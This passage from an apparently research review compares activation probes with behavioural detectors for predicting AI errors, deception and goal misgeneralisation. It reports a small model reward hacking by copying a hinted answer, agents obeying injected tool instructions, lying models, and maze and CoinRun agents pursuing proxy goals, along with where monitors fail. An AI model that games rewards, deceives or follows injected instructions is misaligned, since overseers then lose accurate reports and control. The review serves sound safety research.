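The tests used ordinary validation data, with no deliberate change of city, weather or sensors, so they measure how well the detectors predict errors under familiar conditions. They don't show which detector would work better under a strong shift. The earlier simulator tests did include extreme weather. Ensembles that compare steering angles, which use only outputs, did best there too, ahead of saliency maps.

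### Wrong answers from language models

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested whether internal signals add anything to a behavioural detector on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the models had to give the official identifier of a hacking technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The behavioural detector used the prompt, the answer, the answer's format, token probabilities and the consistency of repeated answers.

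On the identifier task, adding activations raised the AUROC for Llama from 0.9712 to 0.9752, a gain of 0.0040 (95% confidence interval 0.0014 to 0.0075). On the multiple-choice questions, it rose from 0.7689 to 0.8075, a gain of 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515). Activations alone scored higher on the identifier task (0.915), where they added less, than on the multiple-choice questions (0.792).

The gain on identifiers is small partly because there was little room for improvement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes dividing a gain by the headroom, the gap between the baseline and the best attainable score. If the best attainable AUROC is 1, activations closed about 14% of that gap for Llama on identifiers and 17% on multiple choice, so the two gains are nearly the same on this scale. A perfect score may be impossible, in which case activations closed a larger share of the gap.

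A weak baseline also makes activations look more useful. When the behavioural detector for multiple choice used the text of the chosen option but left out Llama's explanation, activations appeared to add 0.0596. Including the explanation cut that gain by about a third.

### When the inputs change

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) offer the best evidence that internal signals can be more useful under a distribution shift. They suspected that ordinary probes fail because the probes use activations that merely accompany correct answers in the training data, so they looked for the part of an activation that the model uses to produce its answer.

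One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The researchers take two prompts that the model, Llama 3 8B, answers correctly. They copy part of the activation from the second, $h_s$, into the first, $h_b$, and let the model continue:

$$h' = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

The columns of $R$ are a few perpendicular directions. Training adjusts them until the copied part makes the model answer the first prompt as if the relevant information had come from the second. Those directions then carry information that determines the answer, such as whether the price is above the lower bound.

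To score a new prompt, the method copies this part of its activation into several prompts the model is known to answer correctly. If the copied part reliably produces the expected answer, the model has probably processed the new prompt in the usual way, and its answer is more likely to be right. The researchers call this counterfactual simulation. It resembles mechanistic anomaly detection, but it aims to predict errors.

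The table compares it with the best of several confidence scores and with an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt. Each row covers one change that should not affect the answer.

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing the right name, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
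| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such tests. Its advantage was less consistent on familiar inputs, and on exam questions the best confidence score did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785). The exam covers subjects from law to algebra, which share little beyond the multiple-choice format, so Huang and colleagues could only partly explain how the model answers. Counterfactual simulation works best when researchers already know what steps a task requires.

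The researchers also compared their method only with single confidence scores. They didn't test whether it improves on a detector that combines the text, the token probabilities and the consistency of repeated answers, which might have done better than a single score.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried the same idea on programs. Two models wrote code and then judged whether it was correct, and the researchers predicted which judgements were right. They used a version of the method that needs less compute, because it trains a probe on the directions in $R$ and requires no copying when it scores a new case. The first rows for each model show averages over changes between Python, C++ and Java. The other rows show results for the change from programming contests to practical tasks that use software libraries.

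| Model and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Probe on directions in $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, new programming language | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-Coder, practical tasks | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.485 |
| gpt-oss, new programming language | 0.536 | 0.668 | 0.646 |
| gpt-oss, practical tasks | 0.598 | 0.478 | 0.599 |

The advantage was clear for only one model and one kind of shift. Confidence was usually the weakest signal on familiar data, but changing the programming language hardly affected it, while the ordinary probes' scores fell by about 0.1. After the shift to practical tasks, confidence outperformed the ordinary probes on both models.

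Even the successful probe mostly identified problems on which Qwen3-Coder's judgements were unreliable. When Campos and colleagues compared only judgements about different solutions to the same problem, the probe's AUROC under a change of language was about 0.62. They also found that directions can control an answer without indicating whether it is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the chosen directions produced the intended judgement more than 90% of the time, but a probe on those directions predicted errors no better than a probe on random directions.

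### Conversations with high stakes

Internal signals have a clearer advantage in the amount of computation they need. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a bad response could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic examples and tested them on other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation, because Llama had already computed the activations to respond.

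Larger language models were better monitors. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best one caught 55% of high-stakes conversations, while the best probe caught 43%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest running the probe on every conversation and sending those with the least certain scores to a language model. This combination outperformed either monitor alone for all but the strongest language model.

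GPT-4o assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text must contain everything needed to reproduce them. A probe can make that information usable with less compute, but a good enough reader could find the same information in the text. Probes can also respond to superficial cues. One probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but its rating changed when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

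*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested how much activations add to a detector based on words, a fairly weak baseline, on the same kind of conversation. Adding them raised the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, the share of high-stakes conversations caught rose by 26 percentage points (confidence interval 15 to 43).

A second test used a stronger behavioural detector, which included forecasts from a larger language model. The task was to predict, before Llama 3.2 3B had written anything, whether it would refuse a request. Adding activations raised the share of refusals caught from 61% to 72%. One would expect activations to help here, because a refusal depends on the particular model as well as on the request.

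The same paper found no clear gain from internal signals in two tests on agents. The detector had to predict whether an agent would obey an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's results in one test, and whether an agent would fail a web browser task in the other. Both test sets were small. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports similarly mixed results in its review of earlier work. Probes matched or outperformed behavioural monitors at several tasks, including detecting dishonest answers to unsafe requests, but internal methods didn't improve an automated agent that audits models for misalignment.

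### Cost, timing and access

Reading activations adds very little time if the model is already running. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* measured no clear delay from saving one layer's activations for a single request, and a delay of 0.067% for eight requests at once. Some other internal methods are slower, including the one based on changing a model's weights and counterfactual simulation, which runs the model again for every prompt into which it copies an activation. Some behavioural checks also take a lot of computation, since measuring the consistency of repeated answers means generating them.

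Activations also become available before the output is complete. Kramár and colleagues note that probes often detect problems earlier than text classifiers, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes lightweight monitors that make predictions while a model is still writing. An early prediction is useful only if the relevant information already exists. A probe can predict some refusals from the prompt, but other choices may not be determined until the model is writing.

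The main practical obstacle to using internal signals is access. A probe requires a model's weights or its developer's cooperation, and it works on the model whose activations it was trained on. Many behavioural detectors need only the text. Others need output probabilities, and the energy score needs raw logits, which a developer may not provide. Someone without access can run an openly available model on the same text and train a probe on that model's activations. This could work for detecting a property of the text, such as whether it describes a high-stakes situation, but it wouldn't show how the original model processed the text.

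### When outputs reveal everything, or nothing

A small experiment from 2026 shows how a nearly perfect probe can be redundant. A researcher trained Qwen2.5 0.5B to solve arithmetic problems, using an automatic checker that also accepted one specific wrong answer, which the prompt included as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task.

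A probe on the activations during the response separated hacked from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. But a program that checked whether the answer matched the hint was right every time. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because the accepted wrong answers tended to be larger than the correct ones. On the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe scored only 0.565, so it gave no useful early warning.

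The researcher then tried to produce a hack that would be harder to detect by rewarding only answers that showed several steps of working. The model learned to solve the problems honestly instead, so the experiment never tested a probe on a hard-to-detect hack, where it would be most useful. The experiment also involved only one very small model and a task whose answers a program can check.

Lies are often harder to check. In July 2026, teams competed to detect them in language models with up to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI's best detector without access to the models' internals averaged an AUROC of 0.926. It used a smaller language model that worked out the correct answer and then judged whether the reply was deceptive. With internal access, the average rose to 0.945.

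That second detector was mostly the same as the first. The main addition was to ask the suspect model whether its reply had been honest and measure how much more likely it was to answer "no" than "yes". This uses output probabilities, so it counts as a behavioural signal here, although it counted as internal access in the competition. The detector used an activation probe only for conversations with tools in which the judge found no factual claim to check. The rise of 0.019 is therefore weak evidence about the value of activations.

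EleutherAI also tested what happens when the replies contain no information. The researchers chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired each question with the same apology for not knowing the answer, which was false for the first group and true for the second. Three language models acting as judges told the groups apart with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could itself answer the question separated the groups better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

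The judges could do this because the questions remained informative. Language models learn from similar text, so they can often answer the same questions. This method should be less reliable if the suspect model knows much more than the judge, or if training has removed some of the suspect model's knowledge. Activations might then provide information that the outputs don't, as they may have done for Claude's unspoken suspicion of being tested.

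The trivia test couldn't measure that advantage because the researchers wrote the reply and Gemma never generated a denial itself. A better test would use a model's own claims of ignorance, some true and some false, on questions the judge can't answer. It could compare a detector that uses the conversation and output probabilities with one that also uses the activations.

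## Does an agent pursuing the wrong goal look unusual inside?

An agent with a misgeneralised goal can finish thousands of familiar levels without error. Its activations might still change in a situation where the wrong goal matters, and a monitor could then raise an alarm before the agent acts. In the most direct test, a novelty score computed from the agent's activations gave no warning, probably because the agent had never learned to represent the object it was supposed to collect. But a similar agent does represent its target, so the result may depend on how much the training levels vary.

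### Moving the coin

Each level of CoinRun starts with the agent on the left. It has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only reward, worth 10, and ends the level. A program keeps generating new levels, so memorising a route doesn't help, but in training the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play this version from screen pixels alone, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

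The agent still collects many coins because they lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reproduced the failure in *CoinRun* with an agent that got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think their agent's skill at avoiding enemies and pits could explain the difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

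When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. Even when the coin was always in the same place in training, the agent ran past it less often than it would have run past an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small effect on its behaviour.

The network has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not discernibly change it. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. A monitor that inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimate would therefore identify the goal as reaching the wall, when the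 agent was just moving right.

### An agent that can ask for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a mentor for help. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels where the coin had been moved. At each step, a rule determined whether the agent asked for help, and if it did, the mentor chose the next move.

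The researchers tested seven rules. Five used the agent's output: the probability of its most likely move, the probability of the move it had chosen, the raw scores behind those two probabilities, and the entropy of all the probabilities. The other two used Deep SVDD, a network that learns to map familiar data close to a single point and uses distance from that point as a novelty score. One rule applied Deep SVDD to the screen image, and the other applied it to the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer.

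The researchers set each rule's threshold using scores from the training levels, then ran each rule on 1,000 levels with moved coins. They compared the rules at equal rates of asking, so a rule couldn't look better just because it made the agent ask more often. They also tried having the agent ask at random, with a fixed probability at every step.

| Basis for asking | When the agent asked | Coins collected |
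|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities and raw scores | Mostly at the right-hand wall | More than with no help, fewer than with random asking |
| Novelty of the screen image | Not reported | Slightly more than with action probabilities |
| Novelty of the activations | Throughout the level, with no link to the coin | About as many as with random asking |

Trinh and colleagues write in their abstract that methods based on the agent's internal state requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. This is true of the rules based on action probabilities, which they count as internal state, although a behavioural detector could use the same numbers. The rule based on activations requested help earlier, but not because the coin had moved. It probably did well for the same reason as requesting help at random, which gave the mentor control early enough to guide the agent to the coin.

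The thresholds also suggest that the new levels looked ordinary to the agent. A threshold that would trigger a request on 20% of training steps triggered one on very nearly 20% of steps in the new levels, and other percentages matched just as closely. If the moved coin had made the agent much less confident overall, it would have made requests more often in the new levels. The comparison is imperfect because the mentor's moves changed which situations the agent reached.

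Late requests still helped, presumably because the mentor could sometimes lead the agent back to the coin. An alarm raised at the wall would help much less in a task where the first mistake is irreversible.

### Did the agent represent the coin?

To find out how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins. Each learned by trial and error when to hand control to the mentor, one from the screen image and the other from only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer. Both helpers did far better than all seven rules, and better than the mentor playing alone. Neither is a realistic safeguard, because a developer who already had such levels could train the agent on them.

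The helper with the screen image asked for the mentor's move 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper with the activations asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay and where the mentor could choose a better jump. The researchers conclude that the agent's activations don't capture the coin's existence. Training did little to encourage the agent to keep that information, since running to the wall always led to the coin. Training a classifier likewise does little to preserve details that don't separate its classes.

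The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. A helper's choices show only which information it used, and it may never have learned to use a faint trace of the coin because asking near ledges already worked so well. A more direct test would train a probe on the same activations to predict whether a coin is on the screen. The experiment also covers only one late layer, one training algorithm and one game.

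An earlier layer may well represent the coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a feature for coins in the third of five convolutional layers in another agent trained on CoinRun. However, the coin was at the end of the level in that game too, so the feature might partly depend on the wall. In one case, the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin.

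Hilton and colleagues also propose that networks tend to form interpretable features for whatever varies in training. When they trained agents on only 100 levels instead of 100,000, they could interpret far fewer of the features. They call the hypothesis highly unproven, but it would help explain why an agent might have no feature for the coin, since CoinRun's obstacles change from level to level while the coin is always beside the wall.

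The clearest counterexample is an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignores it and goes to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese, even when it is outside the corner.

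They checked whether the agent uses these channels by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese. This means an agent can represent the intended target while pursuing something else.

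The maze agent was also less consistent than the CoinRun agent. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes that forced a choice. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, so the goal it pursued depended on the layout.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers as the mentor experiment, supports a weaker version of that experiment's conclusion. The researchers trained helpers in 19 environments, including games and robot tasks. In 15 of them, helpers that received the raw observations did better than helpers that received only the agent's activations or outputs. Asking at random again beat more sophisticated rules in several environments. The paper doesn't replicate the coin result, because its version of CoinRun changed the difficulty of the levels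 and didn't test for a wrong goal.

### When an alarm would help

Whether an internal novelty alarm is useful depends on whether the activations represent the change from training and whether that change is relevant to the intended goal. The table shows the four cases.

| | The change matters to the intended goal | The change doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| **The activations represent it** | Useful alarm | False alarm |
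| **The activations don't represent it** | Silence, and the agent fails without warning | Silence, which is correct |

The moved cheese probably belongs in the top left, although Mini and colleagues didn't test a novelty score, and a score could miss 11 channels out of 128. The moved coin probably belongs in the bottom left. A new background pattern would belong in the top right if the agent represents it but handles it well, as with the harmless Swahili conversations that set off the guard model's novelty detector. It would belong in the bottom right if the network discards it altogether.

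A novelty score can at best separate the top row from the bottom one. Separating the columns requires knowing what the agent is supposed to do, and the activations from training don't contain that information if the agent never learned it. Even when a high score is a useful warning, it doesn't show that the agent's goal is wrong. An agent that had correctly learned to seek cheese might have equally unusual activations when the cheese first appeared in a new place, but it would still go to the cheese.

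The same lack of variety in training can produce both a proxy goal and the bottom left case, as it probably did in CoinRun. More varied training tends to help with both. Langosco and colleagues found that maze agents generalised to the cheese more often as the area where it could appear in training grew, but they continued to rely on location until that area was quite large. Agents trained with moderate variety may therefore be the best candidates for an internal alarm, since they could represent the target and still have the wrong goal.

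Sometimes the new levels contain no new objects or positions. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests with keys in levels that had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A score computed one screen at a time might flag little, because the keys, chests and mazes were all familiar and only the ratio of keys to chests had changed.

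### Situations that distinguish two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise definition of the situations in which a proxy goal matters. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

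$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal falls short of the intended goal, and non-distinguishing otherwise. For example, if a mouse should find cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, a maze with cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, while most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

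An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also earns full reward in a non-distinguishing level, so success on any number of these levels doesn't reveal which goal it has.

Training can fail to correct a proxy goal even if it includes some distinguishing levels. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other 99% and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training has a tolerance of 0.02, meaning that it stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best, it could stop at this agent's policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy. They don't prove that training will produce such a policy.

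The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in three simple maze games. In two of the games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this, closer to the 2% that had worked in CoinRun.

These results show that distinguishing the goals and being novel are different properties of a level. If 1% of 100,000 training levels have the cheese outside the corner, the training data includes about 1,000 such levels. A detector that compares new levels with that data might accept another one as familiar, even though the agent will mishandle it. A maze with an unfamiliar background is novel, but it doesn't distinguish the goals if the cheese is in the corner.

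The researchers' remedy is to look for distinguishing levels during training. They measure regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is far from the corner. An automatic adversary can therefore pick out these levels without anyone knowing what the proxy is, and the agent trains on them more often. In theory, an agent that comes close to minimising its worst regret will also do well under any new mix of the same levels.

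In practice, the method was usually more robust than ordinary training. All its versions prevented the failure in the cheese-in-the-corner game when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. One version that estimated the best reward did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. The method also requires developers to generate distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly in them, which may be hard outside a simulator.

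If an agent reaches levels where its possible goals disagree but gets no reward there, a person can tell it which goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues let a CoinRun agent explore 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. Their company's proprietary method then compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate goals. A person chose between them by looking at one image for each. A single choice was enough because the images came from levels where the two goals disagreed. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%.

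Developers who can read an agent's entire policy might also find the flaw without waiting for such a level. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that uses a decision tree instead of a neural network. In its training maze, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned a solution for that maze alone, and tests with different positions confirmed this. But the agent got stuck in those tests, so its failure was at least partly one of capability. The maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied has 3.5 million parameters, and nobody could read it this way.

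### Which goal carries over?

Even when developers know a goal is ambiguous, they may struggle to predict which version the agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a less intuitive explanation. The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one, and which it uses is arbitrary. A red line on a black background is invisible in the green channel, so an agent that relies on green will find a yellow gem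 but miss a red line.

Agents trained with the same procedure but different random seeds ended up with different goals. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line, others preferred the gem, and most navigated well in either case. But of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

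An internal novelty score would not easily reveal differences in how agents generalise, because an agent that relies on the green channel also relied on it in training. A retrained copy of an agent may also generalise differently from the original.

Brown and Young found more regularity across the maze agents they trained to reach coloured shapes. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour, the reverse of the apparent preference for yellow gems. The agents' goals also depended on their whole training history. An agent trained first on one object and then on another continued to value features of the first, even when the second didn't share them. A feature common to both objects became more important, which limited how much the agent came to value the new feature.

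They also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It gives each object a value, and the agent is more likely to choose the object with the higher value. In the simplest case, training on a goal with features $\phi_g$ gives another object with features $\phi'$ the value

$$V(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi'^{\top} S S^{\top} \phi_g}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2},$$

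where $S$ describes how strongly the network learns each feature and $\tau$ sets the value of the goal itself. Suppose $S$ gives shape a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, with no interaction between them. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has $4/5$ of the red cross's value, because it shares the shape, and a red ring has $1/5$.

The researchers fitted one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages, and did so better than a version that considered only the latest goal. Researchers could use such a model to choose which proxy goals to test for before an agent meets a situation that distinguishes between goals, without examining the agent's activations. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so we can't tell from their data how often a retrained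 agent would depart from the prediction, as some of the yellow-line agents did.

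## Can a wrong goal be read from activations before the model acts on it?

A novelty score can show at most that an agent's situation has changed. A more ambitious monitor would read the agent's goal or next move from its activations. Researchers can often decode where an agent's target is or whether the agent is about to fail. But in nearly every experiment they knew what to look for, because they had written the goal into the prompt, trained the bad behaviour into the model or labelled examples of it. The best evidence that activations on familiar inputs can predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones comes from small networks that classify strings of parentheses.

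### Three times at which a warning could come

The maze agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner, so its goal could be either the cheese or the corner. A warning before its next action would come after the cheese has moved, when the agent is standing at a junction. A warning before any situation that distinguishes the two goals would have to come while the cheese is still in the corner and the same path leads to both. A warning before deployment would give the developer time to retrain the agent.

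Before deployment, the developer can also discover the goal without access to activations by building mazes with the cheese elsewhere and watching where the agent goes. Reading the goal from activations is therefore most useful when nobody has thought of the right test, when the test would be dangerous to run, or when the model might recognise it as a test.

### Decoding a map and a plan

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through square grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. The prompt contained the whole grid as text, and the model chose one step at a time towards a marked goal square. They trained probes to predict what occupied each square from the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning.

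On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe labelled 39.1% of squares correctly and a small neural network labelled 75.7% correctly. The decoded map was imprecise and often marked several squares as the goal, but the best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. After the model finished reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

A second decoder, which predicted the model's moves, got the next move right 66% of the time after the reasoning and 41.5% before it, compared with 25% for guessing. The best decoder predicted the first five moves in the right order only 7.3% of the time. Guessing would get 0.1%, but that is a weak baseline because a route across a grid often repeats the same move. A monitor of this kind could give some information about the next step but little about the destination.

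The decoded map can help to separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief. On average, 58% of the model's moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, although some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by luck.

However, these probes locate the goal stated in the prompt, which isn't necessarily the one the model pursues. In another test, the researchers added a key to grids that had no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The probes had no label for keys, so they couldn't have revealed this behaviour. It is also unclear how the model uses the information that the probes read. Its moves changed when the researchers replaced activations at all layers together, but not when they replaced them at a single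 layer.

### Detecting an objective

*High-level interpretability*, a 2023 research proposal, proposes a way to identify the goal itself. It defines an objective as the criterion an agent uses to select actions. In a maze, that criterion has to include the target's location, so this location should be easier to find in the layers that choose the action than the location of an irrelevant object. The method is to train a probe for each candidate object and see which object's location the network represents best.

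The proposal tests this on maze agents from Langosco and colleagues. One agent was trained with the cheese spread over a large area, and it reliably goes to the cheese. Another was trained with the cheese always in the top right square, and it goes there even when the cheese is elsewhere. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese better in the cheese-seeking agent than in the corner-seeking one or in an untrained network. Probes for a red gem did about as well on the cheese-seeking agent as on the untrained network. The method therefore correctly identified the cheese, rather than the gem, as that agent's goal.

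The corner-seeking agent's activations contain only a weak trace of the cheese, which is a warning sign even if nobody can identify the goal that replaced it. But a strong trace wouldn't show that an agent will seek the cheese, since the agent studied by Mini and colleagues tracks the cheese and still sometimes ignores it.

The method failed to identify the corner as a goal because every network represented the corner's location. It also can't distinguish an agent that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both must represent the cheese's location. Finally, it requires a list of candidate goals. This is manageable for a maze with two objects, but a list for a language model that works in the open world may omit the goal that matters.

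### A policy that a person can read

The behavior of the decision-tree agent mentioned earlier can be read from its tree without a probe. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes this case, which it takes from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). The agent sees a three-by-three patch of squares, and each branch of its tree tests whether a particular object is in a particular square. Following the branches shows that the agent keeps an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and doesn't step into lava. It hasn't learned to get around lava or to look for the goal.

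Neural networks trained on the same maze got stuck in the same way as the decision tree when the goal and lava moved. This failure could be predicted before deployment by reading the tree, but not by looking at the networks' weights. A tree retrained with random positions included rules for recognising the goal and stepping onto it.

This doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, because it depends on the tree being the entire policy. The trees in this work had about 50 nodes on average, and each node tests something a person can name. A network has thousands or billions of weights with no such labels. A tree can be trained to imitate the network, but it may behave differently, so reading it would not reliably show what the network will do. In the thesis, the gap in reward between networks and the trees that imitated them had an effect size of 2.5 to 3.4, where anything above 0.8 counts as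 large.

### Forecasting failure

A monitor could also predict failure instead of reading the agent's goal. *Goal-Drift Probes* (2026) applied linear probes to Qwen2.5-7B as it carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The probes predicted failure three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989.

A failing agent often wanders until it runs out of steps, so a probe could score well just by detecting how long the run has lasted. The researchers therefore used a linear method to remove information about the step number from the activations. The AUC was still at least 0.939 at every layer, so step number alone doesn't explain the result, although nonlinear traces of elapsed time may remain. On two newly collected sets of runs, the AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91, which is probably a better guide to practical use than 0.989.

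Task difficulty is another possible shortcut. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at a task that task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because every attempt gets the same score.

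In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' larger collections of runs, over 99.93% of the comparisons behind the AUROC were between different tasks or different models. When they compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run, and probes on activations were also weak. Prediction improved later in the run. The household probes generalised to types of task they hadn't been trained on, with a mean AUC of 0.99. This rules out memorising which types are hard, but the probes could still be detecting task difficulty in general.

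The same doubt applies to *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which found that probes could predict failure from an agent's first round of interaction. A simple detector that used only observable behaviour was barely better than chance at that point. Abandoning runs that the probes predicted would fail saved up to 60% of the generated text in a crafting game, with a target of letting 90% of the eventual successes finish. After one round, though, the activations contain much more about the task than about how this attempt is going. A probe could therefore save computation by identifying hard tasks, without detecting that anything has gone wrong. The paper also gives ALFWorld as an example of an environment where the early signal was weak. The contrast with 0.989 may be due to timing, since a failure is easier to detect three steps away than at the start.

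None of this shows that the probes detect a wrong goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. An agent with a misgeneralised goal hasn't drifted in this sense, because it still pursues the goal it learned in training. The household probes were trained on failed runs, and different kinds of failure produced similar directions in the activations, with cosines of at least 0.79. The researchers who trained the probes interpret this as a single "about-to-fail" axis. That axis could represent being stuck or confused, in which case the probes might miss an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

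Another of their probes is closer to reading a goal, because it identified which task the agent was working on with 83.4% balanced accuracy. A useful follow-up would be to have an agent competently complete a different household task from the one requested, then check which of the two probes responds. The failure probe might not respond at any point.

### Reward hacking while the model writes

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for a different kind of wrong objective. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking, such as answers that exploit a grading rule. They trained SAEs on the activations of both versions, then trained linear classifiers on the SAE features to tell which version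 had produced each token. Their monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and over the last four layers.

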